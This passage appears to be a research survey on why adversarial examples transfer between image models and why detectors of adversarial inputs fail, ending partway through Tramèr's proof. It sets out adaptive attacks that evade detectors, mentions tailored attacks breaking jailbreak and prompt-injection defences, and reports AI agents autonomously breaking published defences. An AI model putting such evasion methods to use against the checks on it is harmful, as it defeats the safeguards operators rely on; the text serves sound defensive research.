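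Adversarial examples built on simpler surrogate models tend to transfer better. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that examples built on a very heavily regularised linear classifier gave two deeper networks error rates of 48% and 47%, while examples from a lightly regularised one gave 2% and 4%. This comparison isn't fair, because the perturbations from the first classifier were more than twice as large (0.14 against 0.062). But Demontis and colleagues compared surrogates at equal perturbation budgets, and examples from the simpler ones still transferred better on average.

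They also found that surrogates trained on a fifth of the data gave similar results. But their measure of complexity can only compare models of the same kind, such as two support vector machines with different settings, so it can't be used to rank a convolutional network against a transformer.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

The gradient gives the attacker the best direction in which to change an input, but many other directions may work almost as well. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts how many perpendicular directions fool a model, because two models with many such directions are more likely to share some.

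At most 1/α² perpendicular directions can each achieve at least a fraction α of the effect of a step of the same size along the gradient. This is because each such direction has a cosine of at least α with the gradient, and the squares of these cosines cannot add up to more than 1. If a fifth of the full effect is enough to change the label, there are up to 25 such directions. A larger perturbation budget lowers the fraction needed, so this maximum grows with the square of the budget.

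Tramèr and colleagues applied this to two small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with an l-2 budget of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly. They found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate, of which 25 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time, so the adversarial region is continuous and the two models share much of it.

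The often-quoted figure of 25 dimensions comes from that pair of networks and that large budget. For two convolutional networks, Tramèr and colleagues found 15 directions on the surrogate, and about two of them transferred.

They also measured how far each image was from the boundary where a model's label changes. In the adversarial direction, a neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and the boundary of an undefended second network was about 0.32 from the first. A perturbation that goes slightly past one boundary is therefore likely to cross the other. This fits the 2013 result, where the smallest successful perturbations hardly transferred and slightly larger ones did. With an adversarially trained target, the gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63, still too small to stop a perturbation of length 5.

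The boundaries were also close together in directions unrelated to an attack, such as the line from an image of one digit to the nearest image with a different label. Models that label ordinary images the same way also seem to have boundaries in roughly the same places.

Sometimes an attacker doesn't need a surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues averaged all the 3s and all the 7s, then shifted each digit along the difference between the two averages by a total distance of 4. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, and a fully connected network's fell from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network still got 76% right. The first two results fit the linear account well. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that the shift will fool a more complex model some of the time if the model's internal features preserve the direction between the averages closely enough, a condition the convolutional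 network did not meet.

They then built a case where transfer fails. They altered two pixels at the centre of every digit. In 3s, one pixel was positive and the other negative, while in 7s both had the same sign. Neither pixel is informative alone, so a linear classifier can't use them, but their product identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic classifier, which can multiply pixels together, learned to rely on that product.

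Before this alteration, attacks transferred between the linear and quadratic models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but the usual gradient attack fooled only the linear model, and flipping the sign of the two central pixels fooled only the quadratic one. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both. Two accurate but vulnerable models can therefore have different weaknesses. The alteration was artificial, though, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset has a similar property.

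### Non-robust features

The linear and quadratic models stopped sharing weaknesses because they had learned different patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks transfer between ordinary models because separately trained models learn the same patterns, including many that people never notice.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if its value tends to match the label:

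average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ greater than 0.

It is robustly useful if it still tends to match after an attacker has done their worst within the budget:

average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ≥ γ, for some γ greater than 0.

Suppose two features each have a usefulness of 0.5, and an attacker can reduce the first by up to 0.1 and the second by up to 0.8. In the worst case, the first falls to 0.4 and the second to −0.3, which means the second now points to the wrong label. The second is a non-robust feature, which might be a faint texture that really does occur more often on one kind of object. Ordinary training rewards both features equally because it only rewards accuracy on unaltered images. Two models trained on the same kind of data are therefore likely to learn the second feature, and a perturbation that reverses it will affect both models.

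The main evidence comes from a relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier. In one version of the experiment, they altered every training image so that the classifier would assign it to the next class in the list, and labelled it as that class. For example, they perturbed a photograph of a cat slightly towards "deer" and labelled it "deer". Every image in the new training set looks mislabelled to a person.

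A new network trained on images that had been perturbed towards a wrong class, and labelled as that class, classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, where guessing would get 10%. The perturbations had an l-2 budget of 0.5. The visible content of the training images can't explain this result, because images that looked like cats were labelled "deer" and images that looked like deer were labelled "dog". The network can recognise an ordinary deer only if the perturbations towards "deer" contained something that real photographs of deer also contain.

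In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until an adversarially trained model produced nearly the same internal features for both. Starting from an unrelated image was meant to keep other patterns from matching the training image's label. A network trained on the new images in the ordinary way had some resistance to attacks. When they used an ordinary model to make the images, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance. At least part of the vulnerability therefore comes from the dataset.

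Goh (2019) read the relabelling result differently in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspecting that the perturbations also carried faint traces of ordinary, robust features. An image pushed towards "aeroplane" might become slightly bluer, for example, because aeroplanes usually appear against the sky. In a version of the experiment with random new labels, Goh found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Faint traces can help in that version because the visible content is uninformative, whereas in the cat-to-deer version the strong visible content works against them.

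The exchange published with *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* is about whether the new network merely copied the first classifier through its mistakes, a form of distillation (training one model to imitate another). Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network can't be copying parameters. If it copies the first network's features, they argued, that is their own hypothesis, because the copy can be accurate only if those features are useful on ordinary photographs.

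### Adversarial examples built not to transfer

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that a model can also have weaknesses that other models don't share. Nakkiran trained a target network and ten others with the same architecture from different random starting points. Each step of the attack moved the target towards the wrong label while keeping the other ten on the correct one. The attack had to avoid any pattern that all the networks had learned, because such a pattern would fool the other ten too.

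With an l-infinity budget of 8/255, these examples fooled the first network 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained network predict the intended label only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD, the rates were 99.6% on the first network and 52.1% on the new one. The attack did not use the new network to build the examples, so the flaws it found were specific to the first network.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on the non-transferring examples classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. It had learned from the visible content instead, and gave 75.9% of the photographs the shifted label, such as "deer" for a cat. A network trained on PGD examples classified 23.7% correctly and gave 40.4% the shifted label. It did learn something about real photographs from the PGD perturbations, but under these settings the visible content had more influence.

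Nakkiran also found that a network can be vulnerable when its training data arguably contain no non-robust features. The images were almost entirely black or white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of them had the wrong label. With pixel values from −1 to +1, a simple rule based on brightness would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network had been robust after one pass through the training data, so the weakness came from memorising the wrong labels.

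These results show that not every adversarial example exploits a useful pattern in the data. Many people had thought Ilyas and colleagues were claiming that every one does, but they had already written that adversarial examples could have other causes. The results also show that an attack can succeed almost every time on one model without transferring. They fit the explanation of transfer, because when the examples stopped transferring, other networks also stopped learning anything useful from them, as the explanation predicts. Ilyas and colleagues welcomed the result for that reason.

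Nakkiran's objection to the definition of non-robust features is harder to answer. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that has the same values on all the real data and differs only on altered images. Every dataset then has non-robust features, so their existence explains nothing. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows some artificial combinations of this sort, but argue that their experiments support a stronger claim than the definition expresses. If so, the support for their account comes mostly from the relabelling results.

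*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which do not. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes robust and non-robust features as entangled in a network, which would make it hard to alter one without altering the other.

Superposition may be one source of such entanglement. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so changing one feature has a small effect on how the network detects others, and an attacker can add up many of these small effects. This could explain why a network is vulnerable, but it predicts transfer only if features overlap in similar ways across networks.

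### What the surrogate and the target have in common

If shared patterns cause transfer, then transfer should depend on the two models' training data as well as their architecture. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) tested this with 60 classifiers that judge whether a picture of a face is authentic or AI-manipulated. The classifiers covered every combination of six backbones (the main network, such as ResNet-34 or ViT), two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. This gave 3,540 pairs of surrogate and target, counting each direction separately.

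For each surrogate, they altered 2,000 manipulated pictures within an l-infinity budget of 8/255 so that the surrogate would classify them as authentic. They used AutoAttack, a standard package of strong attacks, and CW-EOT, which computes its steps over many slightly rotated, shifted, resized and noisy copies of the picture. The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was when the two models shared a property, after matching pairs of models on the other properties.

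| Property shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same kind of pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same family (convolutional or transformer), different backbone | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight differences are statistically significant, but their order depends on the attack. A plausible reason is that AutoAttack fits its perturbation closely to one network's response to exact pixel positions, and another network with the same backbone may share that response. CW-EOT has to find changes that survive small distortions, and those changes may rely more on patterns learned from data. Mamede and colleagues suggest a similar interpretation but did not measure gradients or internal features.

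With AutoAttack, the average success rate of transferred attacks was 12% between models with the same kind of pretraining, and 2% or 3% between models with different kinds. All 60 models were trained on the same task after pretraining, so this later training evidently did not erase what they had learned before. For the same reason, attacks on commercial vision-language models may transfer more often if the models' encoders had pretraining similar to CLIP's.

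Attacks did not always transfer between detectors with overlapping training data. Some detectors in the study were trained on all four types of manipulation, and others on only one. CW-EOT attacks transferred well between the two groups for three of the four types. For the fourth, edited faces, they succeeded only 13% to 14% of the time, even though the larger training set included every edited face.

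Poor transfer from one surrogate is also weak evidence that the target is robust. Mamede and colleagues found that the average success rate across all surrogates was 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. They then excluded surrogates that had the target's backbone or its complete set of manipulated training images, and found that 64.5% of pictures had at least one version that fooled the target. Attacks made with different surrogates had exploited different weaknesses, although an attacker with a single attempt would not know which version to send.

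Each of the 60 configurations was trained only once, so the study can't separate the effect of a property from chance variation between training runs. In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) approached the same question by training a small surrogate network to imitate the outputs of two larger ones. PGD attacks crafted on the surrogate fooled a third network 95% of the time, compared with 96% for attacks crafted on the two larger networks together. Imitating outputs may therefore be enough to inherit useful attack directions. The evidence is thin, however, because attacks crafted on the larger networks separately already succeeded 93% and 91% of the time, which left little room for differences between methods.

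### Adversarially trained surrogates

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that adversarially trained models make good surrogates. A simple version of the non-robust features account might predict the opposite, because adversarial training teaches a model not to rely on features that an attacker can easily reverse. They used four small surrogate architectures and eight larger target architectures, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version, and attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so a lower number means better transfer.

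| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

These figures include ordinary errors, so only figures in the same column can be reliably compared. Switching to an adversarially trained surrogate lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by 35 percentage points and that of normally trained targets by 6. The advantage also appeared when the surrogate was a convolutional network and the target was a transformer, and vice versa.

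The gain against ordinary targets is less certain. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, Djilani and colleagues found that using an adversarially trained surrogate made attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 much less successful. The two studies used different attacks and models, but the budget may account for much of the difference. Many small changes have little effect on an adversarially trained surrogate, so an attack on it has to alter larger and more visible patterns. A budget of 16/255 is large enough for this, and many models rely on those patterns. At 4/255, an attack may work better if it uses the fragile patterns that only ordinary models share.

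*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon) also uses robust features to improve the transfer of targeted attacks. Shared non-robust features therefore can't be the only cause of transfer. Models can share robust features too, and an attacker who is allowed a large enough perturbation can alter those.

### Which explanations can be true together

Gradient alignment is compatible with every other explanation because it is mathematically necessary for small perturbations to transfer. The surrogate's perturbation must point partly along the target's gradient. The linear account adds a reason why this continues to hold for larger perturbations, and the work on shared subspaces counts how many directions have this property, so all three accounts can be true together.

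Researchers still disagree about what aligns the gradients. Shared patterns in the data explain the relabelling experiment and the effect of shared training images. They less easily explain why AutoAttack transfers so much better between detectors with the same backbone, even when the detectors were trained on different data. Perhaps a backbone makes some useful patterns easier to learn, so two copies of it learn the same ones. Or perhaps the backbone has flaws that appear whatever the training data, and attacks transfer by exploiting them.

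Training new networks on relabelled adversarial images could distinguish between the two possibilities. So far, PGD perturbations have transferred between models and have also helped new networks learn something about real photographs, while Nakkiran's perturbations have done neither. Nobody has yet produced perturbations that transfer widely but from which a new network learns nothing. A researcher could look for them by training two networks with the same backbone on different data, collecting the perturbations that transfer between them, and training a network with another backbone on the relabelled images. If the new network then recognised ordinary photographs, the shared backbone would have led both models to the same useful patterns. If it learned nothing useful, even though other networks with its architecture can learn from ordinary PGD examples, the attacks would be transferring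 because of a flaw in the shared backbone.

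## Detecting adversarial inputs and testing the detectors

A company can run a detector on the inputs it receives, even though it cannot stop others from building surrogates. Most detectors compute a score for each input, such as how unusual its features are, and reject the input if the score exceeds a threshold.

Researchers describe a detector by its true positive rate, the share of adversarial inputs it rejects, and its false positive rate, the share of ordinary inputs it wrongly rejects. A stricter threshold raises both rates, so either one is hard to interpret without the other.

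Carlini and Wagner (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that a single accuracy figure doesn't show how often a detector raises false alarms. Suppose half of the test inputs are adversarial. A detector that catches 20% of the attacks and never raises a false alarm is 60% accurate. A detector that catches 90% of the attacks but rejects 70% of the ordinary inputs is also 60% accurate, though no website could use it. They recommend reporting, at a minimum, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

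### When attacks are rare

A false positive rate of even 1% can be far too high when attacks are rare. Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches 95% of attacks with a false positive rate of 1%. The detector rejects 95 adversarial images and 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary ones, so only 0.94% of the 10,094 rejected images are adversarial.

In general, if a share p of all inputs is adversarial,

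share of alarms that are real = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Catching the last five attacks would raise the share only to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one ordinary image in 10,500. Many researchers work at much higher rates. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), for example, sets its threshold to reject 2% of ordinary images, which on this website would mean about 20,000 false alarms.

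If an investigator opened a case for every alarm, more than 99% of the cases would therefore involve images that nobody had attacked. Staff could look for images that the classifier has plainly mislabelled, but on most sites the classifier's ordinary mistakes would far outnumber the attacks.

### Why success against known attacks is weak evidence

An operator can measure the false positive rate on last month's uploads and expect roughly the same rate next month, because ordinary users are not trying to evade the detector. But the measured true positive rate depends on which attacks the tester used, and an attacker can use a different one.

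*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) compared eight detectors for the image model CLIP on the same altered photographs. Two of the attacks were versions of PGD that differ only in the loss function they try to increase. The detector TTP caught 99.8% of successful attacks with the first loss function and 59.1% with the second, while CSR caught 98.8% and 18.6%. Defend-CLIP showed the opposite pattern, catching 0.1% and 53.9%. Testing with only one of the two loss functions would have led to the wrong conclusion about all three detectors.

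The false positive rate can also change when the ordinary inputs change. Wan and Yang set each detector's threshold on ImageNet photographs, aiming for a 0.5% false positive rate, and then tested the detectors on satellite images. One detector, GeoLID, rejected 57% of the ordinary satellite images. Resetting its threshold on satellite images brought its false positive rate down to 0.2%, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 84% to 29%.

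### What detectors measure

Some detectors look for unusual statistics in the input itself. One early method used principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a sum of patterns, ordered from most to least variable across the training images. Adversarial images of digits contained more of the least variable patterns than ordinary ones did. Another method compares a whole set of images with a set of ordinary ones and tests whether both could have come from the same source. Neither method needs much information about the classifier.

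Other detectors use the classifier's internal activations, the numbers that its middle layers compute. The reasoning is that an image altered to pass as a deer may reach the label "deer" by an unusual route. Kernel density estimation, for example, compares the image with the training images that have the label the classifier gave it:

K(x) = average over those images s of exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

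Here h is the output of the last hidden layer and σ sets how close two outputs must be to count as similar. The detector rejects x if K(x) is low. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) note in *GraphRectify* that replacing the classifier changes the activations such detectors use, so the operator also has to adapt or retrain the detector.

A third approach is to alter the input slightly, for example by blurring the image, reducing its number of colours or padding its edges, and check whether the classifier's answer changes. A fragile perturbation may stop working, while an ordinary photograph of a dog should still be classified as a dog. A related method keeps the image unchanged but switches off random parts of the network (dropout) and checks whether repeated runs give the same answer. These checks may be less useful against query-free attacks than against others, because attackers who rely on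 transfer already use random resizing and similar changes to make their perturbations less fragile.

Finally, a developer can train a classifier on adversarial examples. The classifier can be a separate network with a yes-or-no output, or the original network with an extra "adversarial" class. Many detectors combine approaches, for instance by training a small network on the activations of a larger one. Other detectors look for traces of queries, which query-free attacks do not leave.

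### Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors

By 2017 researchers had proposed detectors of all these kinds, often with detection rates close to 100%. Carlini and Wagner tested ten of them, mainly on MNIST digits and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They defined three levels of attacker knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
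- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and its parameters, and tries to fool it and the classifier together.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but does not have the trained detector or the exact training data.

All three used the attack that Carlini and Wagner had published the year before. It searches for the smallest change x′ − x, measured by l-2 distance, that gives the image a chosen label t:

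minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max(highest other score − score of t, −κ)

The scores are the network's raw outputs before it turns them into probabilities. The constant c balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed. A larger κ makes the network more confident in the wrong label, which requires a larger change but helps the image fool other networks too.

The table shows the results for the first two levels. "Larger change" compares the average perturbation with the one needed when there was no detector.

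| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | Caught 98.5% on digits | Always evaded, 10% larger change |
| Separate network that sees the image | Caught 98% on digits | Always evaded, 13% larger change |
| Separate network that sees activations | Caught 81% of photographs, with 28% false alarms | Evaded, 34% larger change |
| Principal components of the image | Worked on digits, saw no difference on photographs | Evaded on digits |
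| Classifier limited to the first principal components | Not tested separately | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of activations | 92% false alarms on digits, 98% on photographs | No special attack needed |
| Statistical test on a set of images | Missed 100 digits and 10,000 photographs | No special attack needed |
| Kernel density of activations | Worked on digits, failed on photographs | Evaded on digits, 86% larger change |
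| Disagreement under dropout | Caught 75% of digits, 95% of photographs | Evaded 98% of the time on digits, 80% larger change |
| Blurring the image | Undid 80% of weak attacks on digits | Evaded, no larger change |

Several detectors failed against an attacker who was not trying to evade them. The original researchers had mostly tested them on weaker attacks such as FGSM. The network that takes activations as input, for example, caught 99% of the examples from those weaker attacks but only 81% of Carlini and Wagner's, at a false positive rate too high for practical use.

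The perfect-knowledge attacks were adaptive, meaning that Carlini and Wagner designed them with the defence in mind. For a separate detector network, they combined the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class for adversarial images. If the detector's output is D, which is positive when it classifies the image as adversarial, the extra class gets a score of (D + 1) times the highest ordinary score. For example, if the highest ordinary score is 6, D = 0.5 gives the extra class the top score of 9 and the system rejects the image, while D = −0.5 gives it only 3 and the system accepts the image. An attacker who gets the combined function to output "deer" has fooled the classifier and the detector at once, and can use the same search as before.

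That approach failed at first against dropout, which still detected 60% of the adversarial examples. The disagreement score varied on a very different scale from the classifier's scores, so no value of c worked in the search. Carlini and Wagner then looked for a change that gave the wrong label under many random dropout settings at once, and 98% of the resulting digits evaded detection. A detector can thus survive an adaptive attack because the tester chose a poor loss function. On photographs, the attacker had to make the change about five times larger to evade dropout, but people still could not see it. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken.

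They also examined why some detectors had seemed to work. MNIST digits have a black border, and the last principal components mostly describe those border pixels. The detector that used these components had picked up faint grey specks that the attacks left in the border. An attacker could avoid changing the border, and the difference disappeared on photographs, which have no such border. Kernel density estimation relies on adversarial examples having unusual activations for their label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density score than the original photographs, meaning their activations were more typical by this measure.

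Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples come from particular attacks or datasets. An attacker who knows about these properties can usually remove them. The failure of ten detectors does not prove that no intrinsic property exists, but a later theorem, explained in the next section, gives a more general reason to expect that a reliable detector will be hard to build.

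Later defences did little better. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke thirteen more in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count over thirty peer-reviewed defences, including detectors, that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They also cite the 2020 paper's advice that an attacker learns more from a defence's code than from the paper describing it. Researchers should publish their code, but doing so also makes the defence easier for an attacker to reproduce.

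The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports attacks on twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the original evaluations of most of these defences, almost no attacks succeeded, but attacks tailored to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

### When the attacker cannot see the detector

A query-free attacker may not know that the target has a detector. Tests that give the attacker full knowledge may therefore underestimate how well a detector works against query-free attacks.

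Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge tests are a better match. In these, the attacker trained a copy of the detector on separate data and attacked the copy. For the detector with an extra class, they gave the attacker half of the MNIST training set and the defender the other half. The detector and classifier were a single network, so the attacker could see neither. The attack still succeeded 98% of the time, with an average l-2 change of 5.3. That is only 4% more than the 5.1 needed for the same success rate when transferring attacks between two networks without a detector.

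The attacker needed a much larger perturbation without access to the classifier. With full access to an undefended network, an average change of 2.05 was enough. A query-free attacker needs the larger perturbation whether or not there is a detector, and it may also be enough to evade the detector.

Results for the other detectors were similar. Weak attacks on a copy of the activation-based network fooled the defender's version 84% of the time, and making the perturbation 28% larger raised this to 98%. For kernel density estimation, an attacker with only 5% of the training data did as well as one with full knowledge. Against the dropout-based detector, the attack transferred 90% of the time, and making the perturbation 15% larger raised this to 98%.

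These tests were still easier for the attacker than a real query-free attack in some ways. When the classifier and detector were separate networks, Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker the classifier to measure how much security the detector added. The attacker also knew what type of detector to copy and had data very similar to the defender's. The successful transfers were on images of digits, which an attacker can change a lot before they become hard to read.

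The objection has some merit when the attacker does not know the type of detector, which is called the zero-knowledge setting. Dropout caught 95% of such attacks on photographs, although Carlini and Wagner computed those attacks on the target's own classifier. An operator who keeps an unusual detector secret may do well against attackers who never thought about detection, but cannot measure this benefit in advance because it depends on what the attackers know and which attacks they use.

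Randomness keeps the detector's next random draw secret, even from an attacker who may know everything else. Carlini and Wagner considered it the most promising direction. They explain that dropout made a full-knowledge attack almost as hard as a transfer attack, because the attacker had to find a change to the input that works on many versions of the network. Query-free attackers already look for such a change, so randomising a detector probably protects less against them than against full-knowledge attackers.

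*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) provides more recent evidence on both kinds of secrecy, but for purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation instead of rejecting the input. It tested attacks on AI agents that read images of web-shop pages. When the attacker did not know about the defence, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with random noise. When the attacker knew the defence, accuracy fell to 8.3% with compression and 12.1% with noise. Keeping the defence secret thus raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points. The attacker who knew about the random noise could not predict it, but averaged over two random draws at each step. Noise was not clearly more effective against this attacker than compression, which involves no randomness, because the margins of error overlap.

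Full-knowledge tests are useful even if few attackers have full knowledge. A detector that withstands the best full-knowledge attack should also withstand attackers who know less. If it fails, the operator learns that the detector's protection depends on attackers' ignorance and has to judge how long that ignorance will last.

### Three detectors from 2026

Wan and Yang's detector, VoteAlign, has one of the lowest false positive rates reported. It reads CLIP's activations at three depths and averages the scores from three small scoring functions, which were trained on 8,000 pairs of ordinary and PGD-altered photographs. If the average passes a threshold, a separate linear classifier checks the same activations, and VoteAlign rejects the image only if the classifier also flags it.

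They tested VoteAlign on ImageNet photographs with an l-infinity budget of 3/255. PGD changed the classifier's answer from correct to wrong on 3,066 of 5,000 photographs, some of which the classifier may have mislabelled before the attack. VoteAlign caught 99.97% of these 3,066 and rejected 27 of 100,000 ordinary photographs. It caught at least 99.48% for each of five attacks. On the website with 100 attacks among a million images, it would raise about 270 false alarms, and 27% of all alarms would be real, nearly thirty times the share in the earlier example.

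However, none of the five attacks tried to evade the detector. In Carlini and Wagner's terms, the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier and zero knowledge of the detector. An adaptive attacker could compute gradients through VoteAlign's scoring functions, much as Carlini and Wagner did for earlier detectors. The rule that keeps false alarms low would also help this attacker, who would need to get past either the average score or the linear check, but not both. The results are therefore strong evidence only about attackers who ignore the detector. The attacks' perturbation budget is also less than a fifth of the 16/255 that many transfer attacks use.

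Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tested their detector against adaptive attacks. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of it. During training, they repeatedly create images that fool the classifier and mislead the current verifier, then teach the verifier to label those images correctly. The detector rejects an image if the verifier gives too low a probability to the classifier's answer. They set the thresholds for about 5% false alarms and measured 5.1% to 5.6%.

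Their tests used targeted attacks, and the attacker had full access to both networks. The table shows the share of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the detector, averaged over three training runs. The l-infinity budget was 8/255 and the l-2 budget was 3.0.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 photographs | SVHN house numbers | STL-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
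| APGD, l-infinity | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack, then detector-aware PGD | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner style, l-2 | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The attacks were a serious test because the l-infinity ones took 80 detector-aware steps, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far checked that every image they counted produced the intended label and stayed within the budget. PGD attacks aimed at four older kinds of detector evaded them 97% to 100% of the time, so catching nearly half is a real improvement. Most of that improvement came from training on adaptive attacks. Without that training, 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 evaded detection.

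The three l-infinity attacks all rely on similar gradient steps and could miss the same weakness, so their nearly identical results offer limited reassurance. The l-2 attack did much better on two datasets, perhaps partly because its budget is generous. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an l-2 change of 3.0 moves each pixel value by 0.054, compared with at most 0.031 for the l-infinity attacks. STL-10 images are normally larger, at 96 by 96 pixels, so the same budget would allow only 0.018 per value, which might explain why the attack did worse there.

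Even against the l-infinity attacks, the detector would be of little use where attacks are rare. At the CIFAR-10 rates, the website would catch about 43 of its 100 attacks and raise roughly 55,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. Lowering the false positive rate to 1% would reduce the share of PGD attacks caught on CIFAR-10 to 21.5%.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) returns to testing a set of inputs at once, an approach that had failed in 2017. The older test mainly compared the average features of two sets. USAD measures how widely the features are spread and how much adding random noise to each image changes its features. USAD has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when every image in the set is ordinary.

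On CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, USAD detected every set of ten PGD examples. Zhou and colleagues then used a version of PGD designed to also make the set look ordinary by USAD's measures. USAD still detected 82% of sets of ten and 99.8% of sets of twenty. The attack cut detection by the spread measure alone from 100% to 19% for sets of ten, but the response to noise was harder to hide. A different adaptive attack might do better.

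The result applies to batches, and a query-free attacker may send only one image. USAD is therefore better suited to detecting a burst of attacks than a single adversarial image. When 10 of 50 images were PGD examples, USAD flagged the batch only 35% of the time, even though the attack was not adaptive. If the website's 100 attacks were spread evenly among its million images, 19,900 of the 20,000 batches of 50 would contain no attack, and the test would falsely flag about 995 of those. The other 100 batches would each contain one adversarial image, which would probably have little effect on the result.

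### AI agents that break published defences

Designing an adaptive attack used to take an expert. AutoAdvExBench measures how well AI agents can do it on their own, using 51 real implementations of published image defences and 24 versions rewritten as teaching exercises. The defences include detectors, purifiers and specially trained classifiers. An agent breaks a defence if its attack more than halves the share of images handled correctly.

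In the March 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21% of the real defences, more than any other single model. By July, Claude Opus 4 had broken 30%, and the best combination of agents had broken 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have also devised attacks on language models that outperform more than 30 existing methods.

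A defence that the agents failed to break is not necessarily robust, because the obstacle may have been outdated or hard-to-use code that someone could update. In the March version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 real defences, and in half of those cases it never got the defence's code into a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library.

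## Why detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Detectors have failed against adaptive attacks so often that there may be a general reason. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2022) proved that a good detector could, given unlimited computing time, be turned into a classifier that labels adversarial examples correctly, though only for perturbations up to half as large as the detector withstands. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to build such classifiers, with limited success, so a claim to have built an excellent detector deserves about as much suspicion as a claim to have solved robust classification.

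### The theorem and its proof

In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that may reject an input instead of labelling it. As before, x is an unaltered image, y is its correct label, and ε is the perturbation budget.

- A classifier is robust on x if it gives the label y to every input within distance ε of x, including x itself.
- A detector is robust on x if it gives x the label y, and either rejects every other input within ε or gives it the label y.

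Rejecting x itself counts as an error, since otherwise a detector could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

Suppose a detector is robust at distance ε on a share r of images. Tramèr constructs a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share, and at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered images. Given an input z, the classifier does the following:

1. It runs the detector on z. If the detector accepts z, the classifier returns the detector's label.
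2. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches for an input w within ε/2 of z that the detector accepts, and returns the label of w.
3. If there is no such input, it returns a random label.

To prove this works, suppose the detector is robust at ε on an image x, and the attacker moves x to some z at most ε/2 away. There are three cases.

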